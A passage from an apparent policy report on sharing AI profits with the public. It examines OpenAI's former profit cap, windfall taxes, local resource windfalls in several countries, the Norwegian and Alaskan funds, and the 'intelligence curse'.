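One tentative proposal is to pay the public in non-voting shares and let new investors buy preferred shares, which have first claim on the windfall. This protects new investors, but AI developers raise money repeatedly, and each round could put more investors ahead of the public. A company could instead sign on condition that its main rivals sign too. That would remove the disadvantage of signing relative to those rivals, but any one of them could block the deal.

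### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a promise of this kind and then replaced it. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get all profits above that. The threshold was based on each investor's return rather than on world output.

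OpenAI's cap on investors' returns began to loosen long before anyone reached it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the limits would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 620 times in ten years. OpenAI then needed much more capital, and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, could have cut its 2025 investment by up to $10 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October. According to its *Our structure*, all shareholders now hold ordinary shares with no cap: 26% for the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for staff and other investors.

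OpenAI never published the sum of its profit caps. To illustrate what the nonprofit exchanged, suppose the caps would have let investors and staff take $1 trillion in total.

| Total value of OpenAI, $ billion | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 852 | 0 | 222 |
| 1,350 | 350 | 351 |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,300 |

The nonprofit does better with shares if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse if it is extremely successful, which is the case a windfall clause is meant to cover. A warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later, makes up some of the difference, but it pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, an average of about 17% a year.

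*Not For Private Gain*, an open letter that former OpenAI employees and others sent to state attorneys general in 2025, opposed lifting the company's profit caps. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit was giving up far more than it received in exchange. OpenAI argues that it couldn't raise enough money with the caps in place, and a cap yields nothing if the company runs out of money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the change go ahead after nearly a year of talks.

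The nonprofit controlled the company, so the same board was in effect on both sides of the promise. The board took advice from independent financial advisers, but no outside party had a contract to enforce. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition Eyes on OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

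### What the Foundation holds and gives

At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of those assets. By law, most private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the Foundation isn't classed as private.

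The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since grown. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion of commitments over eight months and has paid out several hundred million of that. The Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American nonprofits to which it granted a total of $50 million in October 2026. The Foundation also plans a $25 billion programme for medical research and AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

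Most of the wealth is on paper, and the Foundation can't easily spend shares that have no public market. That may change soon. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June.

The public now has a large charity instead of a claim on extreme profits. The charity is worth more today than any windfall clause, and no such clause has paid out anything. But the episode gives people reason to doubt similar promises, because OpenAI rewrote its cap years before the cap could have cost investors anything.

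### Pledges by founders and staff

Some founders have made personal promises. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Sam Altman signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, promising to donate more than half of his fortune, but that pledge has no legal force. The Founders Pledge, in which technology entrepreneurs commit a percentage of what they make from selling their shares, is binding. Staff who have already moved shares into a charitable fund can't take them back.

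Personal pledges don't put a company at a disadvantage with investors, because outside shareholders lose nothing, but this also means the pledges reach only part of the gains. If founders own 10% of a company and give away 80% of that, the pledge covers 8% of its value, compared with the 12% of annual profits in the worked example. Valenti objects that donors can revoke this sort of philanthropy and direct it to their own taste, whereas a citizen with a legal share can demand that share.

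### Setting the same schedule by law

A law could apply Valenti's rates to every company, so a company that made no promise would gain no advantage over its domestic rivals. Tax authorities already have rules for adding up the profits of related companies, and they don't need a charity to sue on their behalf. On profits of $1.65 trillion, the full 21% corporate tax would be $347 billion, and adding the $195 billion would bring the total rate to 33%. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax is often more legitimate than a private contract and would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. They doubt that governments will pass one, and they expect a national tax to benefit mainly the country that collects it.

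A schedule based on world output measures size, though, which is a poor guide to economic rent. A company with $10 trillion of capital earning a normal 10% return would owe $48 billion under Valenti's schedule at the earlier world output, despite earning no rent, while ten companies each earning $250 billion of pure rent would owe nothing. American excess-profits taxes in the Second World War came closer to taxing rent, taking up to 95% of a company's profit above its own pre-war earnings or a set return on its capital.

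Recent taxes on unexpected profits have often raised less than governments hoped:

| Tax | Forecast | Raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, crude oil, 1980–88 | $393 billion | about $80 billion |
| Britain, oil and gas producers, from 2022 | more than £40 billion over six years | about £6 billion in the first two years |
| Italy, banks, 2023 | several billion euros | almost nothing |

The American and British taxes raised less mainly because energy prices fell. The American one was really a charge on the price of each barrel of oil. Italy's parliament let banks avoid the tax by setting aside two and a half times as much in reserves, and nearly all of them did.

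Valenti's schedule would be less likely to disappoint in this way, since no budget would count on the money beforehand, but it could be repealed. Britain changed the rate or the end date of its levy three times in the first two and a half years, each time to collect more. A company earning 1.5% of world output would lobby to pay less, and would have more money to spend on lobbying than any company has had before.

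## Did local windfalls from oil, mining, hydropower and wind make host places better off?

A host community may get money from a data center through a tax, a contract or a share of profits, but residents gain only if the community turns that money into something they value. Many small places have faced the same problem with money from oil wells, mines, dams and wind farms. Economists who study them often start from the resource curse, the finding that places rich in natural resources often grow more slowly or are governed worse, though its extent is disputed. Much of the early evidence came from comparing countries. Comparisons of towns within one country are more useful to a data center's host, because those towns share the same laws and courts.

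### Private income and public revenue

A windfall can reach residents as private income, through wages, orders for local firms and payments to landowners, or as public revenue, which a local government collects and spends.

Oil and gas drilling in the United States has substantially raised local private income. *Geographic Dispersion of Economic Shocks* (2017), by James Feyrer, Erin Mansur and Bruce Sacerdote, compared counties as fracking spread. Each million dollars of new production added $80,000 in wages and $132,000 in royalties and business income within the county. Wages within 100 miles rose by $257,000, so the drilling county received less than a third of the wage gain. About two-thirds of the wage gain lasted two years.

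Drillers also bid up wages, which could drive out factories. Hunt Allcott and Daniel Keniston tested this in *Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?* (2018), which follows American counties through booms and busts since the 1960s. Local wages rose during booms, but manufacturing as a whole grew too, because many factories in these counties supply the drillers or sell to local customers. Factories that did neither shrank during booms, but the study found no lasting damage to their productivity.

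A data center pays out far less in wages than drilling does. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt campus, each million dollars of annual cost includes about $4,700 for staff, $1,500 for land and $16,800 for taxes. Unlike the drilling figures, these exclude knock-on effects, but the gap in wages is too wide for that difference to explain. Once construction ends, a data center is mainly a source of public revenue, so the best precedents are places where the money passed through a government.

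### Oil and mining money in Brazil, Peru and Colombia

Offshore oil in Brazil comes close to isolating the effect of public revenue, because the rigs are at sea but Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, pays royalties that go to municipalities on land. Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, compared municipalities with more and less oil and found that offshore oil had no effect on the rest of the local economy. Municipalities with more oil collected more revenue and reported spending correspondingly more on public goods and services. But surveys and administrative records showed that welfare payments, services, infrastructure and household incomes rose by less than the reported spending implied, if they rose at all.

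Theft may explain part of the gap, and waste could explain the rest. In an earlier version of the study, Caselli and Michaels (2009) searched news reports and federal police records and found that very large oil output led to more allegations of illegal activity involving mayors.

Peru gives half of the income tax it collects from mines to the regions and municipalities where they operate. Fernando Aragón and Juan Pablo Rud, in *Natural Resources and Local Communities* (2013), used household surveys from 1997 to 2006 to study the area around Yanacocha, a large gold mine. When the mine spent 10% more on local workers and suppliers, real incomes nearby rose by about 1.7%. Municipal revenue and spending also rose, but Aragón and Rud found no evidence that the extra spending raised household incomes. Public spending can still improve people's lives without raising their incomes, for example by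 providing clean water.

Stanislao Maldonado and Martín Ardanaz studied mining transfers to more than 1,800 Peruvian municipalities from 2001 to 2010. Municipalities that received modest transfers became less efficient at providing services. Those that received very large transfers became more efficient but provided less.

One explanation for such results is that people watch their own taxes more closely than money from an oil company. Luis Martínez tested this in Colombia in *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* and found that extra revenue from local taxes improved public services, while extra oil royalties did not. Good administration may also help. *Avoiding a natural resource curse?* covers 1,078 Colombian municipalities from 2006 to 2017, when a reform cut the royalties of oil and mineral producers. Producing municipalities with more efficient administrations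 made more effort to collect their own taxes. A data center's tax bill is more like a royalty than a household tax, since few local voters pay any of it.

### Norway's hydropower municipalities

Hydropower plants resemble data centers in being expensive to build and needing few staff. They supply about 98% of the electricity Norway uses, many of them from valleys with a few hundred or a few thousand residents. As Energifakta Norge's *Taxation of the power sector* explains, the tax system gives municipalities, counties and the state a share each:

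| Payment | Main recipient | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property tax | municipality | the plant's assessed value |
| Natural resource tax | municipality, with a smaller part to the county | kilowatt-hours generated |
| Licence power | municipality | the gap between the market price and a lower licence price |
| Licence fees | municipality and state | the size of the development |
| Resource rent tax | state | profit above a normal return, at larger plants |

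Licence power lets a municipality buy up to 10% of a plant's output cheaply, resell it and keep the difference. If a plant generates one billion kilowatt-hours a year, the natural resource tax of 1.1 øre per kilowatt-hour brings the municipality 11 million kroner (100 øre make a krone). At a licence price of 12 øre, licence power adds up to 38 million kroner if the market price is 50 øre, but at most 8 million if it is 20 øre. The Norwegian Government's *Profits from natural resources will be better distributed* (2022), published when electricity was very expensive, noted that many local authorities had high incomes from licence power.

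Norwegian power companies subtract the natural resource tax, krone for krone, from the rent tax they owe the state. According to BAHR's *State Budget 2026*, a law firm's note, the tax is therefore not normally an extra cost to the company, and it moves rent from the state to the host municipality. An American state could do the same by letting data centers credit a local charge against a state one. The state's rent tax, however, reduces the value on which municipalities charge property tax, so raising the rent tax lowers municipal revenue, as the Norwegian Government's *Increased resource rent tax on hydropower* acknowledges.

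Hydropower payments can be very large for a small place. In 2007, Norwegian municipalities with hydropower revenue had an average of NOK 32,600 a head to spend, compared with NOK 28,300 in other municipalities. Bykle, with 902 residents, had NOK 108,600 a head, half of it from hydropower.

Borge, Parmer and Torvik (2015), in *Local natural resource curse?*, asked whether this money made local services less efficient. They measured efficiency by dividing an index of the quantity and quality of six services, including schools, day care and care for the elderly, by what each municipality spent on them. The data cover about 370 municipalities a year from 2001 to 2007.

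Borge and colleagues found that an extra NOK 1,000 a head in hydropower revenue lowered a municipality's efficiency by 2.6 points on an index that averaged about 105. Checks on different groups of municipalities found drops of 2.4 to 3.2 points. Bad management might itself raise a municipality's revenue, which would make the money look harmful when it wasn't. To avoid this, they predicted each municipality's hydropower revenue from factors no mayor controls, namely the length and water flow of its steep rivers, the year's rain and snow, and the national electricity price.

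Services can improve even when efficiency falls, so the loss is smaller than it sounds. NOK 1,000 was about 4.3% of average revenue. If a municipality spent 4.3% more on the six services and became 2.5% less efficient, residents would get about 1.7% more service. Roughly two-fifths of the extra money would then reach them as services the index measures. Some of the rest may have bought things it doesn't measure, such as more pleasant buildings.

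Hydropower revenue did no more harm than other revenue. Each extra NOK 1,000 from hydropower was associated with a 3.0-point loss of efficiency, compared with 3.9 points for the same amount from other sources. This contradicts the Colombian result, but Borge and colleagues call their comparison preliminary because they could use rivers to predict hydropower revenue and had nothing equivalent for other revenue. They also warn that the result may not hold in countries with weaker institutions than Norway's. Efficiency was slightly higher where the mayor and deputy mayor came from opposing political blocs, which suggests that scrutiny helps.

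Some of the money improved children's schooling. Hægeland, Raaum and Salvanes (2012), in *Pennies from heaven?*, used the location of waterfalls to identify municipalities that could spend more on schools for reasons unrelated to their pupils. The extra spending raised pupils' results at age 16.

### Wind farms and American schools

Wind farms are the nearest American precedent for AI infrastructure, since they are expensive, employ few people and pay property tax to rural school districts. *School district revenue shocks, resource allocations, and student achievement* (Brunner, Hoen and Hyman, 2022) compared 724 districts that got a wind farm between 1995 and 2016 with 10,400 that did not. Wind farms had no effect on unemployment, so the changes below came mostly from tax revenue.

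| Average change after a wind farm opened | Per pupil |
| --- | --- |
| Local revenue | up $873 (15%) |
| State aid | down $75, too uncertain to distinguish from zero |
| Day-to-day spending, such as salaries | up $124 (1%) |
| Buildings and equipment | up $371 (28%) |
| Other spending, mostly payments to the state of Texas | up $425 (42%) |

Test scores, class sizes and teachers' pay did not change. In Texas, where the researchers had fuller records, graduation rates did not improve either. Gains in local revenue were very uneven. The median district gained only about $140 a pupil, while a district at the 90th percentile gained $2,078. The third of districts with the largest gains averaged just 244 pupils.

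The contrast with Norway probably comes from how the money was spent. American districts mostly put it into construction, and new buildings have raised scores mainly in poor cities whose schools were falling apart. Norwegian municipalities could spend hydropower money freely. In Berkeley Lab's *Study Sheds Light on Wind Energy Taxes and Schools*, Brunner said states should direct more of the revenue toward hiring staff and reducing class sizes.

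Oil money may have done some harm to Texas schools. Joseph Marchand and Jeremy Weber's 2020 study of the state's shale boom found that the average drilling district's tax base tripled while test scores fell. Districts spent the money on buildings and debt payments, and teachers left for better-paid work in the boom. A data center would be less likely to draw teachers away because it offers few permanent jobs, though its construction could.

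### When state aid falls as local revenue rises

School districts choose buildings over teachers partly because of how states distribute aid. Many states guarantee each district a set amount per pupil and pay the part the district is not expected to raise itself. Suppose a district has 1,000 pupils and $400 million of taxable property. The state guarantees $12,000 per pupil and expects the district to collect 1% of its property's value. The district raises $4 million, and the state pays the other $8 million.

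A data center now adds $600 million of taxable property. The district collects $6 million more, the state cuts its aid by $6 million, and the schools have the same $12 million as before. If the district had abated half of the data center's tax while the state still counted the property's full value, the district would collect $3 million more, lose $6 million of aid, and have $3 million less than before.

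If a state calculates aid from two-year-old property values, the district gains at first because its aid stays high while the new tax revenue comes in. When the computers lose value, the aid stays low for two years after the tax revenue has fallen.

State school aid formulas often don't count local money raised for construction. Brunner and colleagues identified five states, apart from Texas, whose formulas most discourage spending local money on day-to-day costs: California, Indiana, Iowa, Michigan and Washington. Only 4% of the extra spending there went to these costs, compared with 58% in the other states. Superintendents told the researchers that the aid rules were the main reason.

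Under a Texas program that expired in 2022, a school district could cap a new wind farm's taxable value for ten years when it taxed property to pay for running costs. The full value still counted when the district taxed property to repay construction bonds. After ten years, the state took most of the running-cost tax to share with poorer districts. Texas districts paid the state about 54 cents for every extra dollar of local revenue. Because the state never took the bond money, districts had a strong reason to borrow and build. Illinois districts, by contrast, used some of the money to cut property tax rates.

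Taking back part of a local windfall can be reasonable. Pupils in a district without a wind farm have as good a claim to teachers as pupils next to one, and state aid formulas exist to even out differences in school funding. Wyoming goes furthest and collects all school revenue from wind farms for the whole state. However, a town then gains less from accepting a project its neighbors may not want either.

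A data center's effect on its host's state school aid depends partly on whether the state's formula counts equipment. Virginia's formula measures a locality's wealth by its real estate, residents' income and retail sales, so Loudoun County's tax on data center land and buildings reduces its school aid, but its tax on the computers inside does not.

### Japanese towns that hosted nuclear plants

Japan's nuclear host towns received large payments that later shrank. *Hooked on Nuclear Power* (Onitsuka, 2012) reports that, under laws passed in 1974, the government paid towns heavily while a reactor was under construction and about a quarter as much once it was running. Towns began collecting property tax when the plant started running, but its taxable value fell by half within about five years, and the plant had a legal life of 15 years.

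The Fukushima Daiichi plant stood in two towns, Okuma and Futaba. By 1978 nuclear income made up 88.5% of Okuma's tax revenue. Okuma built a sports center with a gym, a swimming pool and an archery hall, and Futaba's residents demanded similar facilities. Nearby Tomioka, which shared another plant, built a health center with a pool and a hot spring that cost 170 million yen a year to run. Tomioka's mayor later called the spending "an administration-generated bubble".

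Futaba's plant tax peaked at about 1.8 billion yen in fiscal 1983, more than half of the town's revenue, according to Kanda's *BEHIND THE MYTH*, published in the newspaper Asahi Shimbun in 2011. Revenue then fell while the pools and halls still needed heating, staff and repairs. By fiscal 2007 Futaba was spending 30.1% of its income on repaying debt, above the 25% at which the government requires a rescue plan. The mayor, Katsutaka Idogawa, had cut his own pay to zero.

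Futaba responded by asking for more reactors. The town assembly first requested them in 1991, dropped the idea after the power company admitted hiding safety problems, and requested them again in 2007. The second request brought in 3.92 billion yen over four years. Onitsuka writes that even after the March 2011 accident forced Futaba's residents to leave, its mayor still joined others in asking the prime minister to keep building reactors elsewhere.

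Other host towns did better. *Dreams of urbanization* (Ando 2015) compared eight places that got nuclear facilities in the 1970s and 1980s with weighted averages of similar places that did not. In 2002, income per head was 11% higher on average in the host places, though the effects ranged from almost nothing to 62%. The largest gain was at Rokkasho, which has a fuel reprocessing complex and no reactor. Ando links the gains to jobs at the plants and in local services, so the results are a poor guide to data centers.

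Some of the bad results may also have had little to do with reactors. Ramseyer (2020), in *Nuclear Reactors in Japan*, argues that the towns that applied for them were already among the worst run in the country. Okuma and Futaba hosted parts of the same plant, but Okuma, which had four reactors to Futaba's two, spent only 3.9% of its income on debt in fiscal 2007. The difference was probably due partly to Okuma's larger income and partly to Futaba's borrowing to match its neighbor.

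The government eventually paid the subsidies for longer and let towns spend them on maintenance and support for other local industries, according to *The Deep Economic Relationship Between Japan's Nuclear Power Industry and Regional Communities*, an article on the website Nippon.com. Towns with three or four reactors also had steady inspection work and no longer needed new reactors to survive, but they were still vulnerable to closures. When a power company decided in 2015 to retire one of the reactors in Genkai, a town that got nearly 70% of its revenue from nuclear power, the town expected to lose 400 million yen a year and considered taxing spent fuel to make up for it, according to JAIF, the industry's trade group.

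### How far the lessons carry over

American counties publish audited accounts, and their officials face elections and local press coverage, so money is unlikely to vanish as it did in Brazil. A smaller loss, like Norway's, is more realistic. Nondisclosure agreements weaken the scrutiny that limits such losses, because residents who don't know what a data center pays can't check where the money went.

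Control over spending matters at least as much. A council that can use the money for teachers, nurses or lower taxes can choose what residents value most, while a school district whose state penalizes hiring will spend it on buildings. Payments under a community benefit agreement usually aren't counted in school aid formulas, an advantage over a tax, but the contract may require the county to spend them on a fire station or recreation center that it must run at its own expense.

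Saving is more urgent for a data center's host than it was for a town with a dam. Norwegian hydropower turbines last for decades, and local revenue from the wind farms in Brunner and colleagues' sample grew for several years after they opened, probably because tax holidays ended. Iowa, for example, taxes none of a wind farm's cost in the first year and raises the taxable share to 30% by the seventh. Revenue from a tax on computers falls as they lose value. In the representative Atlanta complex described earlier, the equipment tax falls by four-fifths within five years if the owner replaces nothing, a far steeper drop than Futaba's.

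The complex's first five yearly payments add up to about $80 million. If the community saved all of them and earned 3% a year above inflation, it could spend about $2.6 million a year permanently, a tenth of the first payment. If officials instead hired staff based on the first year's tax, they would later have to lay most of them off. One-off projects avoid this problem only if they are cheap to maintain, which is true of a repaired road but not a heated pool. Paying off existing debt also works, because it lowers later costs.

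Data center owners normally replace their computers, so revenue can stay high for much longer than Futaba's did. A rural county with one campus depends on one owner for that revenue, while Loudoun County has so many data centers that no single company's decision would empty its budget.

Basing a charge on electricity rather than equipment value can reduce the fall in local revenue as equipment ages. Norway's natural resource tax depends on the electricity a plant generates, so it doesn't shrink as the turbines age. Norway has since added a duty on onshore wind power, partly to give host municipalities a predictable income, according to Skatteetaten's *Excise duty on onshore wind energy*. A local charge on a data center's electricity use would likewise keep raising revenue while old chips are still running, but it would raise much less at first than a tax on new chips.

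Counties that host data centers could easily face the same kind of pressure that Futaba faced to accept more reactors. A county that pays its teachers from one company's taxes will find it hard to refuse that company a second campus, a weaker noise limit or a longer tax abatement. The best protection is to keep the county's regular spending within what its other revenue can cover, which is easiest before the first payment from the data center arrives.

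## What have national resource funds and citizen dividends achieved?

Norway and Alaska receive oil money that will eventually run out. Each saves part of it in a public wealth fund, which holds government-owned investments whose returns pay for public spending or cash payments. People who want to share the profits of AI often cite the two funds as models. Both have done well so far, but politicians and bad investments have emptied several others.

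### Why save a temporary income?

In 1977 the Canadian economist John Hartwick worked out how a country can live off an exhaustible resource without becoming poorer. Under the Hartwick rule, it invests the rent from the resource in other assets, such as machinery, schools or shares. These assets grow in value as fast as the resource runs down, so people can keep consuming the same amount indefinitely. The proof assumes a constant population and assets that can fully replace the resource.

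Suppose a government expects 100 a year for ten years and nothing afterwards, and its investments earn 3% a year after inflation. The ten payments are worth 853 today. If the government spends 26 a year and saves 74, its fund reaches 853 when the payments stop, and a 3% return on that pays for 26 a year forever. The 74 saved replaces the wealth the country uses up each year, and the 26 spent is the return on the wealth it still has.

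A fund also protects the budget from price swings. A government that spends oil money as it arrives hires teachers when prices are high and dismisses them when they fall. If it instead saves the money and spends a fixed share of the fund each year, one bad year for oil has little effect on the budget.

Saving also lets people born after a resource runs out share in it, though they will probably be richer than the people who saved. The economists Rick van der Ploeg and Anthony Venables argue that a poor country should spend more of a windfall early and invest much of the rest at home, where roads and power lines are scarce.

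These arguments apply unevenly to AI. Computing uses up little that the public owns, so the Hartwick rule has less force than it does for oil, and protection against price swings matters more. Fairness could favor either spending the money now or saving it. If AI makes everyone richer over time, saving transfers money from poorer people to richer ones, but if AI pushes down wages, later workers will need the money more than today's do.

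### Norway

Norway's oil fund receives the petroleum money that the government doesn't need for its budget. The money comes from the 78% tax on oil profits, the state's own shares in oil fields, and dividends from Equinor, an oil company of which the state owns two-thirds. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026), a report from the arm of the central bank that runs the fund, breaks down its value at the end of June:

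| Source of the fund's value since 1996 | NOK billion |
| --- | --- |
| Deposits, less withdrawals | 5,598 |
| Investment returns, after costs | 15,120 |
| Changes in the value of the krone | 1,965 |
| Total | 22,683 |

Only a quarter of the money in Norway's oil fund came from oil. According to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), the fund's value had fallen to NOK 22,014 billion by the end of September. That is about NOK 3.9 million for each Norwegian.

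Since 2001, Norway's rule has been that the government should spend no more than the expected return on its oil fund after inflation. It first put that return at 4%, then lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The actual return averaged 4.3% a year from 1998 to 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*. This year's budget takes NOK 579 billion from the fund, a quarter of all state spending, according to *The Finance Speech* (2026) by Nicolai Tangen, who runs the fund. He attributes its high returns on shares largely to luck, because its growth has coincided with thirty unusually good years for investors.

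Norway's 3% limit on annual spending from its fund held in 2022, when war in Ukraine drove up gas prices and about NOK 1.1 trillion flowed into the fund, more than three times the 2025 inflow. The limit allowed only about NOK 33 billion a year of extra spending from that money.

Norway invests the whole fund abroad. Spending the money at home would push up wages and the krone, making it harder for Norwegian factories to export. Investing abroad also means the fund owns no shares in the Norwegian companies the state taxes and regulates. It can hold at most 10% of the votes in any listed company elsewhere. The state still owns most of Equinor, which it also taxes. But Equinor's profits reach the fund as cash, so a fall in its share price doesn't shrink the country's savings.

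### How Alaska's dividend works

In 1969 Alaska sold drilling leases at Prudhoe Bay for $900 million, several times its annual budget, and spent the money within a few years. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties and lease payments into a Permanent Fund. The fund began with $734,000 and grew to $91.9 billion by June 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Legislators can spend the fund's accumulated earnings by a simple majority vote, but not its principal.

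Every resident who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and meets a few other conditions can claim a dividend. State law sets it with a formula:

dividend = (fund income over five years × 21% × ½) ÷ eligible residents

If the fund earned $22.5 billion over five years and 600,000 people qualified, each would receive $3,938. Brad Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, puts this year's figure at roughly $3,900 in *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026). The legislature instead approved payments of $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs to each of nearly 600,000 people, according to the governor's office notice *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

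| Year | Payment, including any energy relief |
| --- | --- |
| 2021 | $1,114 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200 |

Alaska set its dividend by formula until 2016, when oil prices had collapsed and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money. The state Supreme Court ruled the next year that the legislature decides the amount. A 2018 law limits the state's annual withdrawals from the fund to about 5% of its average value over five years. The law doesn't set the split between dividends and public services, so legislators argue about it every year.

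The Alaska Permanent Fund sent the state $3.8 billion last year, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely. Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) puts this year's transfer at $4.0 billion. Each $1,000 added to the dividend costs about $600 million that could pay for schools, and the state has no income tax or general sales tax to replace that money.

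Keithley quotes the economist Matthew Berman, who called cutting Alaska's dividend "the most regressive tax ever proposed". A $2,700 cut equals 13.5% of a $20,000 annual income but 1.35% of a $200,000 one. Defenders of the cuts answer that poorer families also depend most on schools and health care. An income tax would protect both the dividend and these services, but Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has not reinstated it.

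The fight has also affected saving. For a second year, the state has moved none of the fund's earnings into the protected principal to make up for inflation, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). Earnings left in the fund stay in the part that legislators can spend.

### What the dividend did to work and poverty

Economists usually expect people to work less when they receive money without conditions. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022) by comparing Alaska after 1982, when the dividend began, with a synthetic control built from other states. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

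Jones and Marinescu suggest that some Alaskans worked less, but that residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more staff. Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn found that Alaskans worked somewhat fewer hours because of the dividend, which fits the rise in part-time work. Neither result is much of a guide to what would happen if AI dividends replaced a salary, because a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year is too small to live on.

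Berman estimated in 2018 that Alaska's dividend reduced the share of rural Indigenous Alaskans below the poverty line from 28% to 22%, although the effect has weakened since 2000. Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer found that police in Anchorage dealt with about 10% more substance-abuse incidents and 8% fewer property crimes in the four weeks after the payment.

Alaska's fund is often the model for proposals that would work quite differently. Alaska collected royalties in cash and invested them in a broad mix of assets, whereas Senator Bernie Sanders's bill and OpenAI's proposed fund would both begin with shares in AI companies. Jason Valenti's proposed fee on data centers' electricity is closer to Alaska's method, but it would raise only a few billion dollars a year. After nearly fifty years of saving, Alaska's fund holds about $124,000 per resident. A national fund would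 need $42 trillion to hold as much per person, six times what Sanders's office expects the bill to raise.

### The resource curse between countries

The geographer Richard Auty coined the term "resource curse" in 1993, according to the economist Paul Krugman. Two years later, Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner published the best-known evidence for it. They found that countries whose resource exports were large relative to their economies in 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades, even after allowing for starting income, investment and trade policy. One proposed cause was Dutch disease, in which spending gas or oil income raises wages and the value of the currency until other exporters can't compete.

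Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte objected in 2008 that this measure shows how much a country depends on its resources, not how much it has. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil, and the rest of the economy produces $90 billion in the first and $15 billion in the second. Oil exports are then 10% of output in the first country and 40% in the second. The second looks more "cursed", but its other industries may have been weak before anyone found oil. When they used estimates of the wealth in the ground instead, they found that countries with more of it grew faster.

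Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006) that resources slowed growth where officials could easily seize property or take bribes, but not where courts and civil servants were reliable. Only 15 of the 87 countries they studied met that standard. In a more recent model from Princeton University, regions with more education and trust before extraction begins are more likely to develop diverse economies, but a fall in commodity prices can still push a diversified region into resource dependence.

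Research on politics has reached a similar conclusion. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, by Smith and Waldner, summarises two decades of work linking oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries back to 1800 and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti studied individual oil discoveries and found that most weakened democracy, but not in countries that were already firmly democratic. Norway was firmly democratic when it found oil, after decades of stable government.

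### Funds that lost their money

Norway's first state fund, set up in 1904 as a reserve against national disasters, failed. It bought British, French and German government bonds, which investors then considered among the safest in the world. According to Tangen, the First World War destroyed much of the bonds' value, and Norway closed the fund in 1925.

Nauru, a Pacific island that grew rich from phosphate, saved more than A$1 billion. The fund's managers invested in hotels, office towers and a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that soon closed, while the government borrowed against the properties. By 2004 lenders had seized the most valuable ones.

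Chad promised to save a tenth of its oil royalties and dividends for future generations, a condition of World Bank support for its pipeline. Its parliament abolished the savings fund around two years after exports began so that the government could spend more, including on security.

A well-run democracy can also stop saving its resource income. Alberta, the center of Canada's oil industry, began putting 30% of its resource revenue into its Heritage Fund in 1976 but ended regular deposits in 1987. Thirty years later the fund held about C$17 billion, while Alaska's fund, also founded in 1976, held about US$60 billion. Alaska's constitution required deposits, and its residents received a dividend from the fund that gave them a reason to protect it, though the two places also taxed and spent differently.

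### The intelligence curse

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the resource curse to AI. Most governments now rely on taxes on people's work and spending, so they collect more when citizens are educated, healthy and employed. If AI does most of the work, that revenue will come from a few companies instead. Teaching a child to read would then add nothing to tax revenue, and employers would not need the child as a future worker. Drago and Laine therefore expect governments and companies to invest less and less in people.

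Rentier states live on income from a resource instead of taxing their citizens. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic, partly because their rulers could keep taxes low, hand out favors and pay for large security forces. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that AI could replace the soldiers and officials a state relies on. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to help workers.

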